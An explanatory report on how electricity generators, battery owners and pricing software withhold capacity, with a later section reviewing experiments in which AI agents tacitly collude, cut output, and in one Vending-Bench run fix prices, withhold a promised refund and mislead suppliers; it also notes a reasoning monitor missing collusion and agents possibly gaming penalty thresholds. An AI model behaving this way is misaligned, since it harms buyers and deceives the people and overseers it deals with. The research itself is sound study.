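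Electricity customers sued the two companies, as did a firm that bought power wholesale. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both cases without deciding whether the late cuts had raised prices. Judge Kayatta (2020), in *PNE Energy Supply LLC v. Eversource Energy*, wrote that the pipeline's FERC-approved terms allowed utilities to reserve space and then neither use nor release it. Under the filed-rate doctrine, private parties cannot use antitrust law to challenge conduct that such terms allow. The court criticized FERC's "brief and conclusory statement" about the investigation, according to Troutman Energy Report's *First Circuit Affirms That Complaints About Gas Pipeline Capacity Hoarding* (2020).

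### Rules that rely on the seller's reports

Algonquin charged companies a penalty if their scheduled and actual deliveries differed by more than 5% over a month. But the pipeline compared actual deliveries with the final schedule, which a company could still change in the last hours of the day. A utility could therefore book too much space every day and avoid the penalty by cutting its schedule to match the gas it had taken. A penalty based on the first schedule would have discouraged this, but it would also have punished utilities for honest mistakes in forecasting the weather.

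Durmaz, Acar and Kızılkaya (2024), in *Generation failures, strategic withholding, and capacity payments in the Turkish electricity market*, found strong evidence that companies in Turkey used reported failures to withhold power. They also found that capacity payments, which are meant to keep enough power plants available, made failures last longer. If an owner receives the payment while its plant is broken, it has less reason to hurry with repairs.

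Durmaz and colleagues suggest that regulators check randomly selected failures to verify that they are purely technical, and penalize plants that do not perform. If checks were rare, the penalties would have to be large. Suppose the five-unit company in California falsely reported a ten-hour failure and gained $100,000. If inspectors checked one failure in 20 and always recognized a false one, the fine would have to exceed $2 million to make the lie unprofitable on average. If they recognized only half of the false reports they checked, the fine would have to exceed $4 million.

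Inspectors can easily verify that a tube has burst, but they would find it harder to judge how long the repair should take. It might take three days with overtime and a spare part in stock, or six days without them. An owner who would profit from a higher price can choose the slower repair and report every step truthfully. Owners send outage messages to report new failures or extend existing outages, and they usually have more control over the extensions. A study that counts only new failures would miss this kind of withholding, which is one reason to measure how long failures last, as Durmaz and colleagues did.

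## Batteries trained for revenue or for low system cost

Withholding is harder to detect in a grid battery than in a power plant that claims a burst boiler tube, which an inspector can check. A battery that stands idle while the price is high may be in working order, and its owner can explain that the stored energy will be worth more in an hour or two. Battery capacity in California grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW at the end of 2024, according to the *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) by the Department of Market Monitoring at CAISO, the state's grid operator. The department watches CAISO's markets for abuse.

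Most owners charge their batteries around midday, when solar power makes electricity cheap, and discharge them in the evening, when demand is high and the sun has set. They earn the difference between the two prices, less the cost of lost energy and wear. But charging raises the midday price by adding demand, and discharging lowers the evening price by adding supply, so the price gap shrinks as an owner trades more.

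### Two hours and one battery

Suppose buyers need 2,000 MWh at noon and 6,000 MWh in the evening, whatever the price. The cheapest power plants run first, so the price rises by $1 for every 100 MWh the plants generate. Without a battery, power costs $20 per MWh at noon and $60 in the evening. Each MWh a battery moves from noon to evening raises the noon price by one cent and lowers the evening price by one cent. For simplicity, the battery loses no energy and does not wear out.

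If the owner moves x MWh, the price gap is 40 − x/50 dollars and the profit is x(40 − x/50). Profit peaks at 1,000 MWh. Moving one more would earn the owner $20 but narrow the gap by two cents on the other 1,000 MWh, which costs $20. A planner who wants the lowest fuel cost would move 2,000 MWh, the point at which the gap disappears.

| | No battery | One owner maximizing profit | Lowest fuel cost |
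|---|---|---|---|
| Energy moved (MWh) | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Noon price | $20 | $30 | $40 |
| Evening price | $60 | $50 | $40 |
| Battery owner's profit | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Fuel cost | $200,000 | $170,000 | $160,000 |
| Buyers pay | $400,000 | $360,000 | $320,000 |

The profit-maximizing owner saves $30,000 of fuel, three quarters of what the planner saves. The remaining $10,000 is deadweight loss. Buyers pay $40,000 more than they would under the planner. Half of that goes to the battery owner, and the rest goes to extra fuel and higher profits for power plants.

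The planner's battery saves the most fuel but earns nothing from trading, so trading revenue is a poor measure of a battery's value to society. The planner's battery would also need another source of funding.

A battery that held only 800 MWh would run at full capacity under either goal, just as the 80-room hotel filled every room. Splitting a large fleet among several owners also reduces withholding. If n equal owners each choose the most profitable amount given what the others do, together they move 2,000 × n/(n + 1) MWh. Two owners achieve 89% of the possible fuel savings, and five achieve 97%.

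In *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage*, Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis (2026) prove that a single battery owner achieves at least three quarters of the possible savings if the price rises in a straight line with demand. This holds for any pattern of demand and for the usual physical limits on batteries. But if the price curve bends upward, as it does when the last few plants are very expensive, the owner may achieve only an arbitrarily small share of the possible savings.

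### Forty-eight batteries and up to 48 owners

In *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) trained software to run the same batteries either for revenue or for low system cost. They used a standard test grid with a year of data on demand, wind and sunshine. The grid comes with one 50 MW battery that can discharge for three hours. They put in 48 copies, totaling 2.4 GW and 7.2 GWh, which is roughly enough power to offset a typical swing in demand. In winter, wind and solar output often exceeds demand and the price drops to zero. At other times, the price ranges from about $20 to $35 per MWh.

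Each battery follows a policy, a formula that sets how fast it charges or discharges based on the date and hour, how far demand is from its usual pattern, and how full the battery is. The formula has fewer than 130 adjustable numbers. In each round of training, a computer simulates 1,000 runs of 5,000 hours each, calculates how a small change in each number would affect the payoff, and adjusts the numbers to increase the payoff.

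Brock and colleagues first trained a planner's policy to minimize the grid's total fuel cost. Starting from that policy, they trained others to maximize each owner's revenue, which is what the owner receives for discharging minus what it pays for charging. They did this ten times, dividing the battery fleet equally among 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 or 48 owners.

The single owner earned the most revenue and saved the least fuel. As Brock and colleagues divided the fleet among more owners, total revenue fell and fuel savings rose, both approaching the levels of the planner's policy, which earned the least revenue and saved the most fuel.

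In a sample week, the planner's policy charged and discharged the batteries hard, which flattened the demand left for power plants. The single owner's policy followed a similar pattern but more slowly, so prices varied more and the plants burned more fuel. The owner's batteries still ran every day, so an observer would see nothing like a power plant out of service.

The airlines, hotels and landlords in earlier sections differed in their software, forecasts and staff as well as their goals, so it was hard to tell what caused the empty seats and rooms. In this study, the planner and the single owner control the same 48 batteries, face the same demand and use the same learning method, so the difference between them comes from the goal. The 48 small owners have the same goal as the single owner, so ownership explains the difference between those two cases. The single owner's policy began as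 the planner's policy and learned, without being told to, to withhold capacity because that raised revenue. The same revenue goal did little harm when each owner had only about 2% of the fleet.

Brock and colleagues repeated the training with two price curves, a realistic one and a straight line, and got nearly identical results. They could prove that training leads to a Nash equilibrium with the straight line. Their checks on the realistic curve suggested the same for owners with large shares of the fleet, but were inconclusive for owners with small shares.

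The model leaves out several features of real markets:

- Power flows freely across the grid, so no owner can exploit a local bottleneck.
- Owners have no forward contracts, which would weaken the incentive to withhold, as they did for California's power plants.
- Batteries lose no energy. With real losses, even a planner would leave some price gap.
- Power plants always offer their output at cost, and starting them is free.
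- A policy cannot react to what rivals did earlier, so owners cannot learn to punish each other for undercutting.

Some of these simplifications may make withholding look less serious than it is, and others more serious, so the study is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

### Selling the same energy in two markets

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues (2024) solved a similar problem with algebra in *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets*. Their model has a day-ahead market and a real-time market that corrects for surprises. A single profit-maximizing owner discharges 33% to 50% less energy on average than a planner would. The owner also moves up to half of the remaining sales from the day-ahead market to the real-time market, and responds half as strongly as the planner to unexpected changes in demand.

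The two-hour example shows why an owner would delay some sales. Suppose all power plants can change their output at short notice. The owner agrees the day before to move 667 MWh at a price gap of $26.67, then moves another 667 MWh in real time, which narrows the gap to $13.33. The second batch doesn't reduce what the owner earns on the first, so total profit rises from $20,000 to about $26,700. The hotel in the first section did something similar when it sold its last 50 rooms separately. The battery owner moves 1,333 MWh instead of 1,000, and fuel savings rise from $30,000 to about $35,600.

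Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that a rule against planned real-time sales, meant to stop owners from avoiding the day-ahead market, would backfire. In the example, the owner would go back to moving 1,000 MWh, so both profit and fuel savings would fall. They also find that a subsidy for discharging never reduces generation costs by more than the subsidy costs.

Competition works better in their model. Using 2024 data, they estimate that a single owner would achieve about 85% of the planner's savings in California and 79% in Texas, while five equal competitors would achieve 99% and 98%. But when power lines are congested, a battery may face few competitors in its own area even if the state has many.

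*Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (2026) simulates withholding in a very small market. In the simulations, a single storage owner withheld 71% of the power it would have exported under competition, and grid costs were 37% higher than under competition. With two owners, costs were 17% higher, and with three the difference disappeared.

### What battery owners in California ask for

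Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California*, studied bids from July 2023 to October 2024. For most of the day, storage owners asked for about $200 per MWh on average to discharge in real time. They asked for much less in the late evening, when they wanted to sell.

Ma and colleagues compared these bids with the best bids for a very small owner who knew every later price. Late-evening bids were close to that benchmark, but bids at other times were far above it. Day-ahead bids were usually higher still. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring reports that they averaged $230 above the local price in 2024. These higher day-ahead bids fit the shift towards real-time sales that Anunrojwong and colleagues predict.

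High bids can keep batteries idle when the grid needs them. On 16 August one year, the real-time price spiked between about 4 and 5 p.m., while owners' bids averaged more than $550. Batteries supplied less than 500 MW during the spike. Between 6 and 9 p.m. they supplied over 2,500 MW, although the price had fallen to around $100.

This looks more like a bad forecast than a successful use of market power, because most of the energy sold at the lower price. Ma and colleagues also think the owners probably did not expect the spike. Energy-Storage.news' *California batteries missing out on revenue due to suboptimal bidding strategies* reports a similar finding by Gridmatic, a battery optimization company, which studied 30 Californian batteries and found that many operators used fixed "set it and forget it" bids. Gridmatic estimated that the batteries could together have earned $98 million more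 if they had performed as well as Gridmatic's own best battery.

Bids were also higher on days with price spikes. Owners may have foreseen the spikes and saved energy for them, which can be useful to society. Their high bids may instead have helped cause the spikes. The public data combine all batteries in the state, so they cannot show which owners stood to gain from a higher price.

### A cost that depends on later prices

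A regulator can estimate the cost of running a gas plant from the price of gas and the plant's efficiency, but the main cost of discharging a battery now is often the later sale its owner gives up.

Suppose the price is $80 at 5 p.m., and a battery's owner thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be $60 at 8 p.m. and a 20% chance that it will be $500. Waiting is worth $148 on average, so even an owner too small to affect the price should refuse $80. On four evenings out of five, the owner then sells for $60, and the refusal looks like a mistake or an attempt to raise the price. An owner with market power could also claim to have been waiting for a higher price. To check that claim, a regulator would have to know what the owner could reasonably have expected at 5 p.m.

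An owner can also withhold energy hours before a shortage by charging the battery less. In the two-hour example, the profit-maximizing owner charges only 1,000 MWh at noon and sells all of it in the evening, so an inspector at the evening peak would find no unsold energy. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring notes that the grid operator has no procedure for correcting bids that are too low for a battery to charge for later use.

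CAISO requires many batteries to offer their full discharge capacity, which rules out physical withholding, but owners can still ask for a high price. If congestion might give a battery local market power, CAISO can replace a high bid with an estimate of the battery's cost. For a battery that can discharge for four hours, the estimate is usually the fourth-highest hourly price expected that day, plus 10%. The battery has only four hours of energy to sell, so selling at any other time means giving up the least valuable of the four best hours. In 2024 CAISO lowered bids for 363 MW of capacity in an average hour, which increased battery output by perhaps 35 MW.

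In July 2026 CAISO proposed estimating a battery's cost by adding 40% to the fourth-highest price, instead of 10%, and multiplying the result by another 1.4 before the evening peak. If the fourth-highest price were $100, the estimate would rise from $110 to $140 at the peak and $196 before it. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, in *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), objects that the true cost falls during the peak, because few better hours to sell remain. The department also worries most about market power during the peak, and recommends a multiplier below 1 for those hours.

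### Limits that change with the forecast

In *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence*, Qi and Xu (2025) propose calculating a separate bid limit for each battery. The grid operator would plan the cheapest way to meet demand over the coming hours, with enough spare supply to cover, say, 95% of possible outcomes. The plan implies how much one more MWh of stored energy would be worth at each location. Adding the cost of wear to that value gives the limit, and the operator would reduce any higher bid to it.

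The limit falls as a battery fills up, because each extra MWh is then worth less. It rises when demand or renewable output is harder to predict, because saving energy for later is then more valuable.

Qi and Xu tested these limits on a model of New England's grid. With storage equal to 20% of peak demand, the limits reduced total system cost by an average of 0.17% and raised battery owners' profits by 10.16%. Profits rose because many of the simulated owners had been asking too high a price and missing sales. With more storage and moderate withholding, the limits could reduce profits as well as system cost, because some owners had been gaining from the higher price that withholding caused.

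The operator also has to decide how cautious to be in setting bid limits. When Qi and Xu planned for only 85% of outcomes in a fairly predictable market, owners' profits fell by almost 14%, because the limits sometimes kept them from recovering their true costs. Planning for 99% made the limits too loose to be as effective, so Qi and Xu recommend 90% to 95%. Even a well-chosen limit allows some withholding, because an owner can still bid above cost, up to the limit.

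### Rival batteries that use the same software

Australia publishes bids for individual batteries, which makes it easier to study who gains when a battery stays idle. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) linked these bids to the companies whose software produced them. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two thirds of the capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify.

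Eschenbaum first estimated what each battery's stored energy would be worth if sold later, then recalculated the market for evening peak hours as if the owner had offered some of its unsold capacity at the market price. In some cases the owner would have earned more by selling, even after accounting for the lost later sales. Holding back in those cases made sense only if the software running the battery also counted the profits of rival owners' batteries that it ran.

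This pattern appeared where one program ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. There was no sign of it below 30%, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test. It was strongest in bids that the software had changed within 15 minutes of delivery, when short-term price forecasts are accurate, so bad forecasts are an unlikely explanation. Eschenbaum also tried 500 comparison groups of similar batteries that used other software, and none explained the refusals as well.

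The result still depends on an estimate of what the stored energy was worth, and Eschenbaum did not examine the programs' code. The estimated cost to consumers is modest, at about $5.5 million a year. But if rival owners' batteries act as if they had one owner when they share a program, a market with five battery owners may have fewer than five independent competitors.

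## Learning agents and language models told to maximize profit

The simulated battery owners in the previous section could not react to their rivals' earlier actions, so each could only withhold capacity independently. Most other experiments with profit-seeking AI let every agent watch the market and adjust, to test whether the agents keep prices high together. Few of these experiments measure idle capacity. The clearest evidence comes from the Cournot game, in which sellers choose their output rather than their price, so researchers can measure withholding directly.

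### Two firms run by GPT-4

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of two identical firms for 300 rounds. In each round, the model chose a firm's output and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost. They prompted it to try many strategies and told it that the ultimate goal was "to make MAXIMUM PROFIT".

Each agent received its own past choices, costs and profits, as well as the market price and total output, from which it could calculate its rival's output. It had no information about the rival's costs, whether the rival was a person or a program, or the formula linking output to price. It could leave notes for itself between rounds but could not message the rival.

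The price was 300 divided by total output. With full investment, which cost each firm $15 a round, a unit cost $0.50 to make (the experiment named no currency, so dollars are used here for convenience).

| Output per firm | Price | Buyers pay in total | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (price equals unit cost) | $0.50 | $300 | −$15 |
| 150 (Nash equilibrium) | $1.00 | $300 | $60 |
| 75 | $2.00 | $300 | $97.50 |

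Buyers spend $300 however much the two firms produce, because demand has an elasticity of exactly 1 at every price. Producing less therefore lowers the firms' costs without reducing their combined revenue. If they acted as a single firm, they would maximize profit by producing almost nothing. Few real markets give sellers such a strong incentive to withhold output.

When both firms produce 75 units, each has a reason to expand alone. Raising its output to about 137 would increase its profit from $97.50 to about $110 and reduce the other firm's to about $54. If both stay at 75, each passes up that gain in every round.

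Deshpande and Jacobson ran the experiment nine times. Average prices over the last 50 rounds of a run ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash level. Under the formula, an 80% higher price means 44% lower total output. Some firms produced only half their Nash quantity. The abstract gives prices of up to 200% "above" Nash, but in the results, the peak is slightly more than 200% of the Nash price, or about double.

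If sellers halved output from the Nash level, buyers would still pay $300 but would go without goods worth about $208 to them. Those goods would have cost $75 to make, so the deadweight loss would be about $133 a round.

### Whether GPT-4 held back on purpose

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 was competent at the game, so lack of skill does not explain its low output. When the rival was a simple program that always produced 150 units, GPT-4 settled on its own most profitable output in all three runs. It also did so against a "best-response" program, which calculates the most profitable output given what everyone else produced in the previous round. Investment stayed close to the best level even when output was far below Nash. If two best-response programs had taken over at any point in the nine runs, they would have returned to the Nash output in about three rounds.

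This is reasonable evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of intent. The prompt told each agent that it had produced about 150 units "last time", which is the Nash quantity, so an agent facing a steady rival only had to return to its starting quantity. The best-response programs know the price formula, while GPT-4 had to infer it from a market that its rival kept changing. Deshpande and Jacobson also did not force one firm to expand output to see whether the other retaliated, which is the usual test of whether the threat of retaliation holds output down.

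### Large firms held back while the smallest expanded

In a second set of runs, GPT-4 controlled five firms with baseline market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above the Nash equilibrium level. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities, and the smallest produced more.

Like the small hotel owners in the first section, the smallest firm had little to gain from holding back. Its units cost $0.95 to make, leaving a margin of five cents at the Nash price of $1, and a 12% price rise more than triples that margin. Its profit was more than twice the Nash level, a larger percentage gain than the big firms made by holding back. The same model with the same prompt behaved differently in a small firm, which suggests that GPT-4 was not simply producing too little out of caution.

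Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firms with best-response programs. When they replaced only the largest, the other firms moved closer to their Nash quantities. When they replaced the two largest, which together had 60% of the market, the price fell almost to the Nash level. Results were similar in a six-firm market. Prices there were on average up to 15% above Nash when GPT-4 ran every firm, within 5% of Nash when a best-response program ran the largest firm, and at Nash when such programs ran the two largest.

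The rule removes coordination but not each firm's own market power. In the five-firm market, the largest firm still charges $1 for a product that costs it $0.65 to make. A regulator would also have to know the demand curve to check that a firm was following the rule, and Deshpande and Jacobson concede that this would be tricky in a market that keeps changing.

### Newer models divided the market instead

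OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and Deshpande and Jacobson ran their experiments between August 2024 and March 2025. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its Cournot market had two firms and two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs were reversed, so the firms could divide the market by each specializing in its cheaper product.

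The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialization and market concentration exceeded the Nash level. Without any rules, half of the 90 runs reached 4, which the researchers call severe collusion. Pairs of different models reached 4 about as often as pairs of the same model.

But firms that divide a market do not necessarily produce less. In the earlier experiment that they set out to replicate, Lin and colleagues had often seen splits of about 80 to 5. If those figures are units, the two firms together make 85 of each product, compared with 73 at the Nash equilibrium, and the price is $57.50 instead of $63.33. Buyers would be better off than under ordinary competition between two firms.

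The profits support the same conclusion. The two firms together earned $79,829 in an average run without rules. At the Nash equilibrium they would earn about $2,889 a round and reach that total in fewer than 28 rounds. The agents saw a rolling history of 30 rounds, and Lin and colleagues' runs lasted 50, so these runs were probably longer than 28. If they were, the firms earned less per round than at Nash, most likely because they produced too much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a large "profit excess", but their figure matches the result of comparing a whole run's profit with one round's Nash profit.

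So there is good evidence that newer models divide markets, but this experiment does not show that they hold back output as GPT-4 did.

### Generators that learn to bid

Unlike language models, which start with some knowledge of how markets work, reinforcement learning agents start with none. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four reinforcement learning agents to sell power on a small simulated grid. Together, the generators could produce 157 MW, and customers needed 66, 85 or 96 MW regardless of price.

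Each agent chose only how steeply its asking price rose above its true cost, up to a cap of €4,000 per MWh. It could not declare a plant unavailable, so it could withhold capacity only economically. Total output could not fall, so the waste, as in California, would come from an expensive plant running in place of a cheaper one.

The researchers built 18 versions of the market, varying demand, the differences between the generators' costs, and whether power lines could become congested. They trained the agents for 100,000 auctions in each version. Markups were generally modest without congestion, but with congestion they were much higher and tended to grow with demand, because a generator behind a full power line faces fewer competitors.

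Generators can charge a high markup without colluding, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran further tests on three of the congested markets. In one, they forced a generator to maximize its short-run profit and watched how the others responded. In another, they retrained the agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. Finally, they let each generator in turn choose its best short-term bid, to see whether deviating would raise its profit at first and then leave all the generators worse off.

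| Test | Two markets with low demand | Market with medium demand |
|---|---|---|
| One generator breaks ranks | Rivals cut their bids, then raised them again | No clear response, and the generator kept its gain |
| Little memory or foresight | Bids did not generally fall, but rivals stopped punishing | Bids hardly changed |
| Everyone pursues short-term profit | Profits rose at first, then mostly fell below the starting level | No such pattern |

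Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the medium-demand market shows ordinary market power. Their memory test supports the first conclusion less than their summary suggests. They expected agents without memory to bid lower, but those agents did not. They still counted the result as support because the punishments disappeared, but an agent that cannot remember a rival's move can hardly punish it.

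The medium-demand market is the more important case for withholding because its generators kept prices above the competitive level without any sign of coordination. Puller found a similar pattern for most of the markup in California. A regulator looking for collusion would clear these generators even though their customers were overpaying.

### Airline-like markets with a fixed stock

An earlier experiment more closely resembled the airline problem. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) trained pairs of agents to sell a fixed stock over 20 periods, after which anything left was worthless. Each seller had 440 units per period. It would sell practically all of them at the Nash price of about $1.69, but only 365 at $1.93, the price that maximized the two sellers' joint profit, leaving 17% of its stock unsold.

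The trained agents colluded, although in theory sellers in this market should not. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both sellers should compete then. That leaves no credible way to punish a price cut in the second-to-last period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The agents did tend to cut prices near the end. On a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the joint maximum, agents trained with PPO, a common learning method, reached 0.43, and agents trained with DQN, another method, reached 0.23. By the study's demand formula, two equal sellers at 0.43 would leave roughly 4% of their stock unsold.

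Sellers with less stock behaved more competitively. At 365 units each, the Nash price and the joint-profit price would be equal, and neither seller would hold back units, like the 80-room hotel that fills every room at a high price. Longer selling periods increased collusion by leaving more time to punish a rival. Collusion fell with slow learning rates and with training methods that kept changing what each agent was trying to learn.

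The agents also needed a lot of training: 1,000 complete selling periods for PPO and 50,000 for DQN. An airline with one departure a day on a route would take 137 years to reach 50,000 departures. It could train its agents in a simulator, but they would then be learning about simulated rivals.

Language models largely removed that obstacle. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Without special training, the agents soon charged well above the Nash price. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. When the researchers went back to an earlier round and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes, the agent charged more, so this worry was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

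### A vending business and a price floor

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives models a wider choice of ways to make money. In its Vending-Bench test, a model spends a simulated year running a vending machine business. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance.

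In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In a version where several models run competing vending machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also promised a customer a refund that it did not pay, and told suppliers it would buy only from them when it did not intend to.

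This is evidence of price fixing and deception, but not of idle capacity. A price floor probably reduces drink sales, but the test scores the final bank balance and does not measure how many worthwhile sales the floor prevented. The result shows that a model with email and a profit goal may propose an explicit agreement, which the agents in the Cournot experiments could not do.

### Telling a model not to collude

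Several researchers have tried to stop agents from raising prices together. Two of them used the same simulated market as Fish and colleagues, in which two sellers each set a price and serve everyone who wants to buy, at a cost to the seller of $1 a unit. Each seller sells about 47 units a round at the Nash price of $1.473, but only about 36, or 23% fewer, at $1.925, the price that maximizes their joint profit.

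*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) mainly tested a small version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 20 runs per condition. Garra tested the larger DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs per condition.

| Model | Remedy | Average price before | Average price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek-R1 | Tell it to avoid collusion | $1.67 | $1.90 |
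| Small DeepSeek-R1 | Say its behaviour and thoughts are monitored | $1.67 | $1.57 |
| Small DeepSeek-R1 | Fines set by another copy of the model | $1.67 | $1.64 |
| Small DeepSeek-R1 | Adjust its internal activity | $1.67 | $1.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | Tell it to avoid collusion | $1.55 | $1.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Say the market is monitored | $1.73 | $1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Deduct hidden damages from profit | $1.73 | $1.51 |
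| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Add a third seller with random prices | $1.73 | $1.33 |

When the small model was told to avoid collusion, each seller's sales fell further, to about 35 units, which is fewer than a monopolist would choose, and its profit fell too. The model seems to have become confused rather than more collusive, but it still priced buyers out. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.4 charged almost exactly the Nash price. Even without the instruction, its price of $1.55 implies only about 2% fewer sales than at Nash, so most of the harm to buyers came from paying more for the units they still bought.

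Warnings about monitoring had mixed effects. Telling the small model that the government was watching its thoughts, but not its behaviour, did not lower the price. The fines were a weak test because the copy of the model that set them had instructions to fine as little as possible and leave the firms' profits almost untouched. It took only about 4% of those profits. In a market with three sellers, the average price rose after the fines began.

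The internal adjustment worked much better. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the 50 moments in its reasoning that did most to promote collusion and the 50 that did most to promote competition. They then pushed its activity towards the competitive pattern. Pushing it the other way raised the price to $1.77. A second language model, asked whether the written reasoning looked collusive, gave a probability of 32% to 34% at every setting, so a regulator who relied on reading the agents' reasoning would have missed the change.

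Garra's hidden damages accumulated as long as a firm kept its price above the Nash price, and were larger when the average price was higher. The agents saw only that their profits were lower, not why, but they still cut their prices, which suggests that they were responding to the lost profit. To calculate the damages, the regulator has to know the Nash price and the monopoly price, and nobody knows these exactly in a real market. The third seller needed no such calculation, and it pushed the other two sellers' prices below $1.38, the Nash price for a market that includes such a seller.

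### Written principles and enforced penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared written rules to penalties in their two-product market. In one set of runs, every prompt included written principles that forbade collusion and dividing the market. In another, a program monitored the firms' output and penalized suspicious patterns. It began with a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could finally suspend it. Firms could earn back their good standing.

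| 90 runs each | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written principles | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written principles had little effect overall, and the effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Penalties lowered the score for every model and every pair of models.

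As with fines for false breakdown reports, the penalties have to be large enough to make up for the cases the program misses. The program intervened often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The comparison probably overstates how well the penalties worked, because the program checked for specialization and concentration, and the collusion score uses the same two measures. A firm could avoid fines and improve its score by making more of its expensive product, even if buyers got neither more goods nor lower prices. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Since the firms seem to have been producing plenty already, the experiment does not show that penalties would make firms release output they were withholding.

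### The objection that collusion is fragile

Some economists doubt that results like these would hold outside the laboratory. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel made this case in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) against experiments with Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Deshpande and Jacobson cite the paper as pointing to a lack of evidence for systematic collusion. Others argue that such agents get stuck at a high price because they stop exploring too early, not because they have learned to reward and punish each other. If so, a firm would gain by replacing its stuck agent with a better one.

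Language models do not need the long training that made Q-learning impractical, so part of this criticism no longer applies. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Jussi Keppo and colleagues object instead that most experiments pit identical agents against each other, whereas real sellers differ in patience and data. Keppo and colleagues find that these differences weaken collusion between language models, as does adding more sellers.

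The other experiments partly support this. GPT-4 raised prices by more than 80% in some markets with two firms, but by at most 32% with five. Adding a third seller to the small DeepSeek model's market cut the average price from $1.67 to $1.55. The wording of the prompt also affects prices. Garra gave DeepSeek-V3.1 two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The model charged $1.73 when told not to undermine profitability, and $1.40, which is below the Nash equilibrium price, when told instead that a lower price usually sells more.

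Other kinds of variety made less difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairing models from different companies did not reliably stop them from dividing the market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that random swings in demand of up to 50% left collusion about as strong as before. The paper also argues that real markets may make coordination even easier because they have stable competitors and predictable seasons, but the experiments do not test this.

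The objection is strongest for markets with many different sellers, where the high prices in these experiments depend on agents tolerating each other's restraint. It is weaker where one seller can gain by withholding alone, as the generators in the medium-demand power market did. The Nash benchmark is also below full use of capacity. In Deshpande and Jacobson's market with two firms, sellers who did not cooperate at all would still produce only half of what buyers would take at a price equal to the unit cost.

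## What can be written into the objective

The owner or a regulator could fill the 150-room hotel from the first section only by changing the pricing program's goal or limiting the prices it can charge. A ban on collusion would not help, because the owner has no rival to collude with. The price is 200 − q when the hotel sells q rooms, and guests cost nothing to serve, so a program that maximizes revenue sells 100 rooms at $100 each and leaves 50 empty, which wastes $3,750 of value.

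### Three ways to fill the hotel

The designer could add the guests' consumer surplus to the program's goal. When the hotel sells q rooms, that surplus is q²/2. If each dollar of it counts for w dollars of revenue, the program maximizes

q(200 − q) + w × q²/2

The objective peaks at q = 200/(2 − w), which is 150 rooms when w, the weight on guests' savings, is 2/3. The 150th guest brings in $50 but lowers the price by $1 for everyone else. A revenue maximizer counts that whole dollar as a loss. Under this objective, only a third of it is a loss, because guests' savings offset the other two thirds. Across about 150 rooms, that loss totals about $50, matching the $50 from the 150th guest.

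A regulator could instead charge the owner for each empty room. With a charge of t dollars, the program maximizes q(200 − q) − t(150 − q), which peaks at q = (200 + t)/2. A charge of $100 fills the hotel because it offsets the $100 of revenue that the hotel loses by filling one of its last rooms. The full hotel pays no charge and keeps its $7,500, whereas leaving 50 rooms empty would earn $10,000 and cost $5,000 in charges.

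A price cap of $50 also works. The hotel can no longer raise its price by selling fewer rooms, so every room up to the 150th adds $50 to revenue.

All three repairs have the same result on this night. The table shows how many rooms the hotel sells on other nights if nobody adjusts the repairs. On the busy night, the price is 300 − q and guests cost nothing to serve. On the slack night, the price is 120 − q and each guest costs $40 to serve.

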